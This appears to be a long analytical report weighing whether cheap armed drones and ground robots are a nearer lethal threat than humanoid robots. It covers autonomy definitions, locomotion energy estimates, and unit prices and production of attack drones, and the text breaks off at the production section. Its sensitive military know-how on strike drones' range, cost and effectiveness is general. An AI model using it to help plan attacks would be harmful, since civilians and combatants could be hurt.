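# Armed drones, loitering munitions and humanoid robots: which is the nearer lethal threat?

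## The machines and what counts as a near-term threat

Armed robots are machines that carry a weapon with no person on board. Most of those in service today fly, or roll on wheels or tracks, while someone steers them from a distance. In the war in Ukraine, small flying weapons, many of them single-use, now cause most of the casualties. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande put drones' share of strike missions there at roughly 80 percent on both sides. Public debate often calls armed robots "killer robots", a label that campaigners against such weapons promoted, according to *From guided missiles to autonomous lethal weapons*, an overview in the French research magazine Polytechnique Insights. The label usually brings to mind a metal soldier on two legs.

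In 2026, the Ukrainian military opened a competition for new ground robot designs and illustrated the press release with an AI-generated image of Terminator-style robots firing at human-shaped targets. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes that image alongside a real engagement near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and taken cover in small buildings. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns. No humanoid took part, and people controlled all five machines.

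The claim at issue is that small armed drones, loitering munitions and cheap wheeled or tracked robots are a more immediate lethal danger than humanoid robots. Judging it requires separating how lethal a machine is from how autonomous it is, which people often confuse. A drone under a pilot's control can kill as surely as one that finds its own target, while a robot that walks around a warehouse unaided may be highly autonomous and harmless. Someone who hears that robots killed five soldiers may wrongly imagine that the machines acted on their own, or, on learning that people were steering them, wrongly decide that little has changed.

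### The machines

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using its onboard camera. It often carries an explosive and destroys itself in the attack. Ukrainian units sort these drones largely by propeller size. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that seven-inch models were the most common in 2022 and that demand has since moved to nine- and ten-inch quadcopters, which lift more and fly further. The Vyriy-10, made by the Ukrainian firm Vyriy Drone, is a ten-inch model.

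A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area for a target and then destroys itself by hitting it. The crew of Russia's Lancet, a well-known example, launches it from a rail, watches the ground through its camera and picks a target. Arms companies designed loitering munitions as weapons, whereas FPV drones came out of hobby racing, and loitering munitions still cost more as a result.

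A one-way attack drone flies a long route to a chosen location and explodes there. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran-2, is the type that people in Ukrainian cities know best. According to Bondar and Mande, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025 alone, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

In this report, a ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks. Most of those in Ukraine look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks, and they became prominent by hauling supplies to cut-off positions and bringing out the wounded. Some are now used in combat. In July 2026 the Ukrainian army put an ARK-1 with a machine gun onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land south of Mykolaiv.

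Legged machines are rarer in war. A quadruped robot, or robot dog, walks on four legs. The US Air Force has tried one, the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, for patrolling its bases. A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. The G1, a familiar example from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 1.3 metres tall and sells mainly to laboratories and developers. A few armed humanoid prototypes exist. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that quadrupeds were much more likely than humanoids to appear at the front. The Ukrainian army complains that humanoids are heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

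These types overlap. Ukrainian crews can turn a single FPV airframe into an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries, so a count of FPV drones may include some that aren't weapons. An FPV drone that lies in wait for a vehicle is acting as a loitering munition. Russia has fitted some of its Shahed-type drones with cameras and data links, so a person can steer them much as an FPV pilot would. Unitree sells a robot dog with wheels for feet. The name of a type doesn't show who or what chooses the target.

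### From remote control to autonomous weapon

The usual standard for that question is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how intelligent the machine is or what shape it has.

The operator of a remote-controlled machine watches its video, steers it and decides when to strike, using a radio, satellite or cable link. If the link fails, most of these machines crash or drift off course. The directive, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided weapons. Read literally, that exemption would seem to cover hand-flown FPV drones.

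With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch. The directive classes this as semi-autonomous, a category for weapons meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone against one column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who sends the same drone to hit any tank of a given model it comes across is using an autonomous one. The hardware can be identical, so an investigator may not be able to tell from the wreckage alone which kind of weapon was used.

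In a human-supervised attack, the weapon selects and strikes the target while a person watches and can call it off. Soldiers and policy analysts call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack with no further input from the operator. One practical argument for the glossary's definition is that a supervisor has very little time to call off a fast drone on its final approach.

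An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, pointed out that the 2023 revision dropped "human" from the older wording, "human operator". The change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes them as weapons that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" once someone has activated them. The ICRC (2026) repeated this definition in March. The ICRC also explains how a strike happens. Sensors collect information from the surroundings,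 the weapon compares it with a generalised "target profile", and a match triggers the attack. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, nor exactly when or where the force will land.

A basic Shahed is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person chooses where it explodes and the drone selects nothing itself. It may look autonomous in the everyday sense, since it may fly for hours with nobody at the controls. A small drone that dives on the first thing matching a stored profile meets both definitions, even if it flies for only five minutes.

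No international body has agreed on a definition, and sources use the word "autonomous" to mean different things. Ukraine had no legal definition when the 2025 CSIS study appeared, and Ukrainian officials and firms often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned, or for a drone with basic help in navigation or aiming. In Washington the dispute is over how much the term should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, arguing that the lethal decision increasingly happens there. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published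 a new text by the start of December.

American policy slows the development and fielding of autonomous weapons but does not forbid them, and contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a former Pentagon official's list of myths on the subject, discusses this misconception at some length. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior approval for most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

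Most drones in use today still have a human pilot, and usually a crew. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who approves the strike. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. That figure is two years old, and Noone reports that full autonomy is becoming more common among both sides' aerial drones, but people have piloted the overwhelming majority of the drones that caused the casualties so far.

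### Near-term, and five tests

"Near-term" means the next one to three years, counted from December 2026, so the window closes at the end of 2029. Three years is long enough for an army to buy and field something that already works as a prototype, but too short for most things that still need a basic advance in engineering. Longer forecasts are risky in this field. For example, the French overview, which does not mention Ukraine, described drones as "not competitive" in high-intensity conflict. That judgement has aged badly, though the overview did note that militaries were starting to worry about small civilian drones with crude explosives.

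Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's effort to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. On 30 November 2026 its leaders set 1 October 2027 as the date by which a new Autonomous Warfare Command should reach initial operational capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Creating a headquarters does not itself arm anyone, but it suggests where American money will go before 2029.

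Five tests make it possible to compare machines as different as a ten-inch quadcopter and a walking robot.

1. How many exist now? Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and has several thousand ground robots. A weapon that exists as a handful of prototypes has to get through factories, training and supply before it can kill many people, and three years is not long for that.
2. How much harm does each do? Total deaths and injuries count here, and so does harm per machine, because a common weapon that usually misses can be less dangerous than a scarce one that rarely does.
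3. Who can get them? Price is part of the answer. So is whether the parts are on open sale, and whether an armed group or a single attacker could manage without a state behind them.
4. How far do they depend on an operator? A crew of several people for each strike limits how many strikes an army can make in a day. It also keeps a person in a position to refuse. Software that removes the crew removes both limits, so this is the test on which autonomy bears most directly on lethality.
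5. How well can they be stopped? Defenders can jam a link, shoot a machine down or simply stay out of its reach. The answer moves quickly. Ukraine's ground robots rely heavily on Starlink satellite terminals, and Tollast warns that Russia is working with China on ways to block the service.

The first two tests measure the danger in 2026, and the other three concern how fast it could change. A humanoid that scores close to zero for numbers and harm today could still become a near-term threat if it were cheap, easy to run and hard to stop. Defending the claim about drones therefore requires evidence that this is unlikely before the end of 2029, as well as current casualty figures.

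Different kinds of evidence bear on different tests of a near-term threat. Engineering estimates of energy, load and balance show what a machine could do at best, but not whether anyone will build it in quantity. Prices and production figures indicate how many machines there are and who can get them, though a drone that leaves the factory may never reach a target. Records of deaths and injuries are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come from parties to a war and often group different weapons together. Reports of onboard targeting, many of them from manufacturers or examinations of wreckage, can establish that a capability exists, but seldom how often anyone uses it. Accounts from ground-robot units show what works in mud and under fire. Humanoid trials are mostly demonstrations in conditions the maker chose, so their failures are more informative than their successes. Expert argument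 is weakest as evidence about the present and most useful for judging what comes next, especially when specialists who disagree about policy expect the same machines.

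## Engineering estimates: energy, load and control

An armed robot has to support and move both its own weight and whatever it carries. Flying, rolling and walking machines use very different amounts of energy to do this. Simple physics gives a rough comparison, and recent measurements of real robots show where it is wrong.

### Why flying, rolling and walking differ

A drone stays up by pushing air down. Air gives way, so the rotors have to keep setting fresh air in motion for as long as the drone is off the ground, and a quadcopter hovering on the spot uses power without getting anywhere. The least power that hovering can take is

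P = √((mg)³ / (2ρA))

where P is the power in watts, m is the drone's mass in kilograms, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of the air (about 1.2 kg per cubic metre near sea level) and A is the total area the rotors sweep, in square metres. A rotor's lift equals the momentum it gives to the air each second, while the power it needs equals the kinetic energy it gives to that air. Momentum rises with the speed of the air, and kinetic energy with the square of the speed. A large rotor that moves a lot of air slowly therefore needs less power than a small one that moves a little air fast. Weight is expensive: with the same rotors, a drone that doubles its weight needs 2.8 times the power.

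The formula describes an ideal rotor. *Reducing the Power Required for Multi-UAV Tethered Payload Transportation* (2026), a study of several drones lifting one load on cables, adds corrections to it for drag on real blades and losses in the motors.

The ground supports a wheeled or tracked vehicle, so the vehicle uses no energy to hold itself up and can stay in place with its motors off. When it moves, it uses energy to bend its tracks and compress the soil. The force it has to overcome is roughly its weight multiplied by the coefficient of rolling resistance, which is small on a hard road and larger in mud.

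The ground also supports a walking robot's weight, but legs waste energy that wheels do not. At every step the body comes down over one foot, and the robot has to redirect it upward over the other. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, describe this handover as a major contributor to the work of walking. The knee motors also have to hold a bent knee against the body's weight, and a motor that pushes without moving turns all the electricity it draws into heat. In people, the ankles supply 40 to 50 percent of the positive power of walking, with help from springy tendons. In Choi and colleagues' simulations of the Unitree G1, the ankles supplied only 5 to 11 percent and the hips did most of the work.

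Engineers compare such different machines by their cost of transport, P / (mgv), where v is the speed in metres per second and the other symbols are as defined above. This ratio has no units. A cost of transport of 0.2 means that moving a machine one metre along the ground takes as much energy as lifting it 20 centimetres.

### A ten-kilometre trip

Suppose a drone, a humanoid and a tracked robot each carry a load 10 km.

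The drone weighs 3 kg, including a 1 kg load. Its four ten-inch propellers, the size on the Vyriy-10, sweep a total of about 0.2 m². The formula gives about 230 W for hovering. If the propellers and motors together turn 55 percent of the battery's energy into useful work, the battery must supply about 415 W. At 15 m/s the drone arrives in 11 minutes and has used about 77 watt-hours (Wh), if cruising takes the same power as hovering.

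The humanoid weighs 80 kg and carries 20 kg. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) lists similar figures for the Phantom MK-1, a military humanoid from the American company Foundation, with a weight of 79 to 82 kg and a load of up to 20 kg. The humanoid walks at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary human pace, on an assumed 500 W. The trip takes two hours and uses about 1 kWh.

The tracked robot weighs 300 kg, including a 100 kg load, and the coefficient of rolling resistance is 0.15. These are assumed values for a modest vehicle on soft ground. The tracks have to push with about 440 newtons, which takes 1.2 kWh over 10 km, before losses in the motors and gears.

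| Machine | Load | Time for 10 km | Energy | Energy per kg of load | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 3 kg with load | 1 kg | 11 minutes | 77 Wh | 77 Wh | 0.94 |
| Humanoid, 80 kg without load | 20 kg | 2 hours | 1,000 Wh | 50 Wh | 0.46 |
| Tracked robot, 300 kg with load | 100 kg | 2 hours at walking pace | 1,200 Wh at the tracks | 12 Wh | 0.15 |

With these inputs, the drone is the least efficient way to move a kilogram and the tracked robot is by far the most efficient, but only the result for the tracked robot is reliable.

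The 55 percent efficiency assumed for the drone is optimistic. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, tested 44 pairings of motor and propeller. They use typical efficiencies of 60 percent for propellers and 75 percent for motors, or 45 percent overall, and found that flying at the speed that gives the longest range takes about 9 percent more power than hovering. With both corrections, the drone draws about 550 W and the trip takes about 100 Wh. A 5 m/s headwind would increase the energy needed by half.

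The method is reliable for this purpose. For DJI's Mavic 3, a 0.9 kg camera drone, it predicts 48 minutes of flight and 32 km of range, against the manufacturer's 46 minutes and 30 km. Across six commercial drones, its predicted flight times were within three minutes of the specifications. Range was harder to predict, and the method gave the older Mavic 2 24 km against a specified 18 km. None of the six is an attack drone, and a load slung outside the frame would probably add drag.

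The 500 W assumed for the humanoid is even more optimistic. It implies a cost of transport of 0.46 for the robot alone, whereas the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts current humanoids above 0.7 and people at about 0.2. At 0.7, with the load included in the weight moved, the trip uses about 1.9 kWh, or 95 Wh for each kilogram delivered, which matches the corrected figure for the drone.

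The tracked robot still needs less energy than the humanoid under much worse assumptions. If the rolling resistance doubles to 0.30 and 30 percent of the battery's energy is lost before reaching the tracks, it needs 35 Wh per kilogram. More efficient walking would not close the gap either. A humanoid that walked as efficiently as a person would need about 27 Wh per kilogram, while the tracked robot on the original soft ground, with the same 30 percent loss, needs about 18.

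Energy efficiency is a poor guide to which machine makes the better weapon, though. The drone uses little energy in total because its load is small and it doesn't have to come back. A reusable humanoid needs enough battery for the 20 km round trip, which takes four hours. Twenty drones could carry a total of 20 kg to twenty different places using about as much energy as the humanoid needs to deliver 20 kg to one.

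Time exposed to attack may matter more than energy. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes a front where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the line. The whole trip in the example lies inside that zone, where the drone spends 11 minutes and the humanoid spends two hours each way.

### Standing still, and running out of battery

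The comparison changes when a machine has to wait. Hovering for 11 minutes uses as much energy as the trip did, so a drone that waits for long has to land or perch. A tracked robot can sit in a hedge for days with its drive motors off, powering only its radio and camera. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a proposed set of design principles for humanoids, notes that a humanoid must continuously use energy to stay upright, while wheeled machines don't.

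Measurements suggest that balancing accounts for only a small part of the power a standing humanoid uses. *Stay Seated* (2026), a study that taught a G1 to push itself around on an office chair, measured the robot's battery draw in a single one-minute trial per posture. The robot drew 111 W standing and 101 W sitting, so most of the power went elsewhere, presumably to the computers, sensors and electronics that keep the motors ready. One trial per posture is thin evidence, but *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026) gives an even higher total of 135 W at rest. At these rates, the G1's 421 Wh battery would last roughly three to four hours while standing.

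A humanoid could lie down and switch itself off, but it would then have to boot up and stand before acting, while a tracked robot has to do neither.

A robot that both walks and rolls gives the fairest comparison of the two. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *X2-N*, a 30.7 kg humanoid whose feet are wheels that lie flat for walking and stand upright for rolling when it turns its ankles. They sent it back and forth along an 8-metre strip of indoor PVC floor for 160 metres in each mode and measured the power drawn from the battery. Standing still, it used 74 W. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, it used 111 W rolling with its knees straight and 173 W walking. Walking therefore took nearly three times as much power above the standing level as rolling did.

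Ning and colleagues report costs of transport of 0.32 for rolling and 1.65 for walking, but the walking figure seems to reflect a speed well below the one commanded. A robot of that weight using 173 W would have a cost of transport of about 0.57 if it walked at the commanded 1 m/s. The published energy for walking 16 metres, about 8,100 joules, fits 173 W only if the robot took some 47 seconds, or about a third of the commanded speed. Ning and colleagues mention trouble tracking that speed. With a battery the size of the G1's, the robot would cover almost 9 km at the commanded speed and about 3 km at the speed it seems to have reached, so it would not finish the ten-kilometre trip at either speed.

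Most of the lower published figures for cost of transport leave out the power used by the electronics. Choi and colleagues measured the G1's cost of transport at between 0.44 and 0.58 when walking forward, but they counted only the power at the joints. For a robot that draws more than 100 W before it takes a step, the figure will be considerably higher when measured at the battery.

### Heat

Legged robots often stop before their batteries are empty because a motor overheats. The heat in a motor grows with the square of the torque, and a leg has little room to shed it. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) at Woven by Toyota, a Toyota subsidiary, measured the effect in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. They tested a Unitree Go2, a robot dog weighing about 16 kg, carrying a 5 kg load and set to walk at 1 m/s. With a conventional learned controller, it shut down after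 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The robot stops as soon as any one of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C.

A learned controller is software trained to walk by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning. It is hard to train one to keep the robot's motors cool, because a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up and each simulated trial lasts only a few seconds, so the temperature hardly changes and provides no useful signal. Ségas and colleagues built a small thermal model of the robot that predicts, from about a second of walking, the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle. They then penalised gaits whose hottest motor would settle at too high a temperature.

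The retrained robot stood taller, on straighter legs, and walked 10.0 km in 174 minutes before its battery ran out. Its power draw fell from 244 W to 142 W. The comparison uses one run per controller, and the new controller ran in the warmer room, which if anything put it at a disadvantage.

A legged robot has actually walked the ten-kilometre trip with a 5 kg load. It used about 410 Wh, or 82 Wh per kilogram carried, so a good robot dog needs about as much energy per kilogram as the drone. The walk took almost three hours, indoors on a flat floor.

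Humanoids have the same problem, with fewer legs to share the load. According to Ségas and colleagues, the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid cooling in its leg motors, which adds weight, cost and power draw.

Putting wheels on the legs does not remove the difficulty. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026) reports tests of a wheeled version of the same robot dog on a public course over three days. Ségas and colleagues note that heat had built up in its hip joints until the engineers redistributed the load. With measures to reduce heat in place, the robot completed all six runs, each lasting more than an hour, without overheating. On one run the battery fell from 89 to 46 percent. A person had to step in on two runs, once because a parked truck forced the robot towards oncoming traffic that it could not detect.

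### Four rotors, two tracks, dozens of joints

The only moving parts that matter on a quadcopter are its four rotors. Speeding up all of them makes it climb, and speeding up some of them tilts it, so it travels in the direction of the tilt. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza note that a simple rule, thrust in proportion to the square of rotor speed, holds very well in a hover and breaks down only as the drone goes faster. Gusts, branches and wires are real hazards, but air is much the same everywhere, and the flight software doesn't need to account for what the ground is made of.

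A tracked robot is simpler still. It has two drives, one for each side, and steers by running them at different speeds. It is stable with the power off. RAND lists mechanical simplicity, spare parts and cost as the reasons most ground robots still use wheels or tracks. But a ditch, a stairwell or a heap of broken concrete can stop a tracked robot.

The G1 in the laboratory studies has 29 powered joints. Dexterous hands add about 20 each, so a humanoid with two of them has about 70 joints to coordinate. Its feet can push on the ground but can't pull on it, and they slip if they push too hard sideways. Each footfall changes which forces are available. If a brick rolls underfoot, a force included in the controller's calculations disappears.

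A standing humanoid behaves like an upside-down pendulum, so it has little time to correct a lean. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, a small uncorrected lean nearly triples every 0.3 seconds. A tracked robot whose software freezes for a second rolls on a short distance or stops.

The three machines also fail differently. A quadcopter that loses a rotor usually crashes, which ends the mission, though many are meant to be destroyed in the attack anyway. When a tracked robot loses a drive it stops, and another vehicle may be able to tow it home or take over its load. A humanoid falls, and the fall can do more damage than the original fault. *SafeFall* (2025) says that a single uncontrolled fall can destroy the sensors of a 30 to 80 kg robot, ruin its actuators (the powered joints) and put it out of action. An 80 kg robot is also hard to drag out of a trench.

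### What learned controllers have improved

Humanoids walk far better than they did a few years ago, and any forecast to 2029 has to allow for further improvement. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that an older system, which planned each footstep in advance, took the humanoid Nadia 5.3 metres over rough terrain at 0.079 m/s. It estimates a person's speed on similar ground at 0.7 m/s. At Nadia's pace, 10 km would take 35 hours.

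The newer learned controllers perform much better. *SSR* (2026) describes a humanoid that walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, high platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. That is about 0.54 m/s, not far below the human figure, but the ten-kilometre trip would still take five hours. *SOLO* (2026) reports a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route and a continuous climb of more than 100 stairs, using a single depth camera. A person with a joystick chose the speed and direction throughout, so the robot controlled only its foot placement.

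These are the best runs, and a success rate is more informative. *RPL* (2026) reports ten runs by a G1 along a 50-metre course with a 20-degree slope, stairs and stepping stones 25 centimetres across, counting any misstep as a failure. The robot completed six. Two of the failures happened on the stones, one happened on the stairs, and the fourth involved the 2 kg payload. The course was deliberately hard, and a small tracked robot could not have attempted the stones. Still, with a 40 percent chance of failing every 50 metres, a robot would have almost no chance of completing a long journey over such ground.

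Learned controllers have also made falls less damaging. SafeFall's software monitors the robot continuously, takes over only when a fall is unavoidable, and then positions the body to protect its most expensive parts. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) combines preventing falls, softening them and getting up again in one controller for the G1. In one test, experimenters cut all motor torque for half a second, and the robot recovered its balance when the power returned. It could also get up with a 2.7 kg load on a slippery surface. Armies would want much larger and heavier robots, which hit the ground with more energy, so a method that protects a robot 1.3 metres tall may not protect one of 1.75 metres. Even the winner of the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, on a rehearsed course, hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up again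 (Scientific American, 2026).

The gains in energy efficiency are more modest. Choi and colleagues trained the G1 in a simulation where gravity was tilted by five degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. They wanted the robot to learn an efficient gait while walking was easy and keep it afterwards. When they also gave it recordings of human walking to imitate, the real robot's cost of transport going forward was 16 percent lower than with the recordings alone. Without the recordings, the saving was 4.5 percent, which is within the scatter between trials. Backward walking did not improve in either case. Savings of this size are useful, but they would not extend a two-hour battery life to eight hours.

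### Hands

The best argument for a humanoid is that it could use things made for people, such as door handles, ladders, vehicles and, in principle, weapons. That depends on its hands, which can break. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites reports from robot installers that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. It also notes that the company Figure found the forearm was the most common point of failure when it tested its humanoids with the carmaker BMW.

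Manufacturers rate the leading robot hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so at those ratings a hand would last one to two months. The survey warns against this estimate because a laboratory cycle may only involve closing an empty hand, and nobody has matched the loads or agreed on what counts as a failure.

Some cheap research hands do well in this kind of test. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a 3D-printed hand whose seven motors cost about $209 in total. It opened and closed more than 400,000 times, over 90 hours of movement, without a cable breaking. In *ORCA* (2025), another open design grasped an object 2,250 times in two and a half hours and was still working when the test was stopped. Neither test involved rain, grit or a 5 kg object, so they don't contradict the survey's bad reports. But they suggest that engineers can improve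 durability, and that a humanoid's hands in 2029 could be much better than those of 2026.

An armed drone or tracked robot needs none of this. Its weapon is mounted on the frame, so it has no equivalent of a humanoid's least reliable part.

### Where the estimates stop

Nearly all the measurements of legged robots were made on flat indoor floors, in dry weather or on courses that the experimenters chose. Choi and colleagues' G1 walked with an overhead safety sling that didn't bear its weight but would have caught it if it fell. Cold drains batteries, and mud increases the energy needed for every kind of ground movement. No comparable figures for power draw are public for the larger military humanoids, so the worked example assumes 500 W.

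A more basic limit of these estimates is that they don't measure how useful a machine is in a fight. The tracked robot does best on energy per kilogram delivered, yet flying drones carry out most of the strikes in Ukraine. The calculation leaves out whether anyone sees the machine coming, whether the weapon hits and what the target is worth. It also takes the task as given. A drone is well suited to crossing ten kilometres of open ground, but a cellar at the far end may still require a person. RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade through obstacles in ways that robots still can't match, and the few legged machines that come closest have done so with loads of two or three kilograms.

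## Prices, production and procurement

The "price" of a drone or robot can mean three different things. The list price is what the maker asks. The contract price is what a buyer agreed to pay, divided by the number of machines, and it often includes software, spare parts, training or control stations. The build cost is what the maker spends on parts and labour, which outsiders can usually only estimate. Comparisons of cheap drones with expensive robots tend to mix all three.

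In a public dispute in Ukraine in the summer of 2026, the journalist Yurii Nikolov compared the prices of two drone makers, SkyFall and Fire Point, and alleged corruption. Oleksandr Karpiuk, who had served in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, replied that the comparison was unsound. LB.ua's *Як рахують вартість дрона* (2026), on how makers set drone prices, explains that comparing drones of different classes can mislead.

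### What the machines cost

In July 2026 the Kyiv Post reported that an FPV drone had destroyed a Russian attack helicopter, and gave the drone's price in the headline, *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). Two days earlier, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) had described a €90 million ($103 million) German purchase of 50,000 drones from SkyFall, which also built the drone that hit the helicopter. That is about $2,060 per drone, about five times the headline price. The drones in the German deal carry targeting software from the American firm Auterion, which presumably explains some of the difference, but there is no published breakdown of the total.

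The Ukrainian firm Vyriy asks much less for a drone with terminal guidance. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives a list price of 18,500 hryvnias, about $415 at the mid-2026 exchange rate, for a Vyriy-10 fitted with the TFL-1, a small guidance module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law. The makers say the module adds about 10 percent to the cost of the drone, which would be less than $40. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a November 2025 summary of reporting by Le Monde, gives $50 to $100 for the module and says that is under a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. The two accounts can't both be right about the same drone. Either the makers were selling the combination cheaply to win orders, or the "typical" drone is a larger one.

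American small attack drones cost more. The Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 per drone at first and $2,300 by the last round of buying (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*).

Loitering munitions from traditional arms companies cost far more again. The best-known American one is AeroVironment's Switchblade, which a soldier can carry and launch from a tube. DefenseScoop's *Army awards deal to AV for new Switchblade 400 kamikaze drone* (2026) reports a contract of nearly $1 billion in 2024 and a $186 million order in February 2026, but no unit price. Dividing the Army's budget requests by the number of rounds gives a rough upper limit. According to the aggregator Particle News, the Army wants $109.5 million in fiscal 2027 for 430 rounds and 53 control units, or at most about $255,000 per round. For fiscal 2026, SMG Conferences reports a request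 of about $68 million for 294 rounds, 98 control units and other items, or at most about $231,000 per round. The only direct unit price, $170,000, comes from an aviation blog, Bolt Flight's *U.S. Army’s $170,000 Switchblade Drone Battles $500 FPVs*. The blog is a weak source, but its figure is below both limits. The usual figure for Russia's Lancet is about $35,000, a press estimate from 2023.

LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs between $10,000 and $55,000, about the same as the Iranian originals, according to TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal. *LUCAS*, an article in a defence procurement newsletter, puts the price at $35,000 to $40,000 under a first production contract worth $30 million, enough for about 800 drones. Russia doesn't publish what it pays for its own version. The Pentagon is willing to pay more for drones that can navigate without GPS. In a November 2026 competition,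 it capped prices at $130,000 for a medium-range drone and $250,000 for one that flies at least 600 nautical miles, according to *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones* (Faisal, 2026).

Price figures for ground robots and legged machines are less exact. Ukrainian tracked cargo robots sell for very roughly $10,000 to $30,000, and a gun mount or satellite terminal costs extra. Unitree launched the most basic version of its Go2 robot dog at $1,600 in 2023, its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024, and a smaller humanoid, the R1, at $5,900 in 2025. Versions that laboratories can program cost considerably more. Military prototypes have no settled price, and $100,000 is a rough guess.

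| Machine | Price each | Kind of price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, SkyFall | $400 | Press figure (Chiu) | July 2026 |
| FPV drone with TFL-1 guidance, Vyriy | About $415 | List (Scroll.media) | July 2025 |
| FPV drone with Auterion software, SkyFall | About $2,060 | Contract average (Chiu) | July 2026 |
| US small attack drone | $5,000, falling to $2,300 | Planned contract (Lopez) | December 2025 |
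| LUCAS | $35,000 to $40,000 | Contract (*LUCAS*) | First production run |
| Switchblade | $170,000; at most $255,000 | Press figure (Bolt Flight); budget ceiling (Particle News) | Fiscal 2027 for the ceiling |
| Unitree R1 and G1 humanoids | From $5,900 and $16,000 | List, at launch | 2025 and 2024 |

None of these figures is a build cost. The $400 drone's price is probably the closest to one, because many firms compete to make nearly the same drone and have little room for profit.

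### How many exist

*Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, January 2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts. By July, President Zelensky was claiming actual output of 10 million drones of all kinds a year and a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

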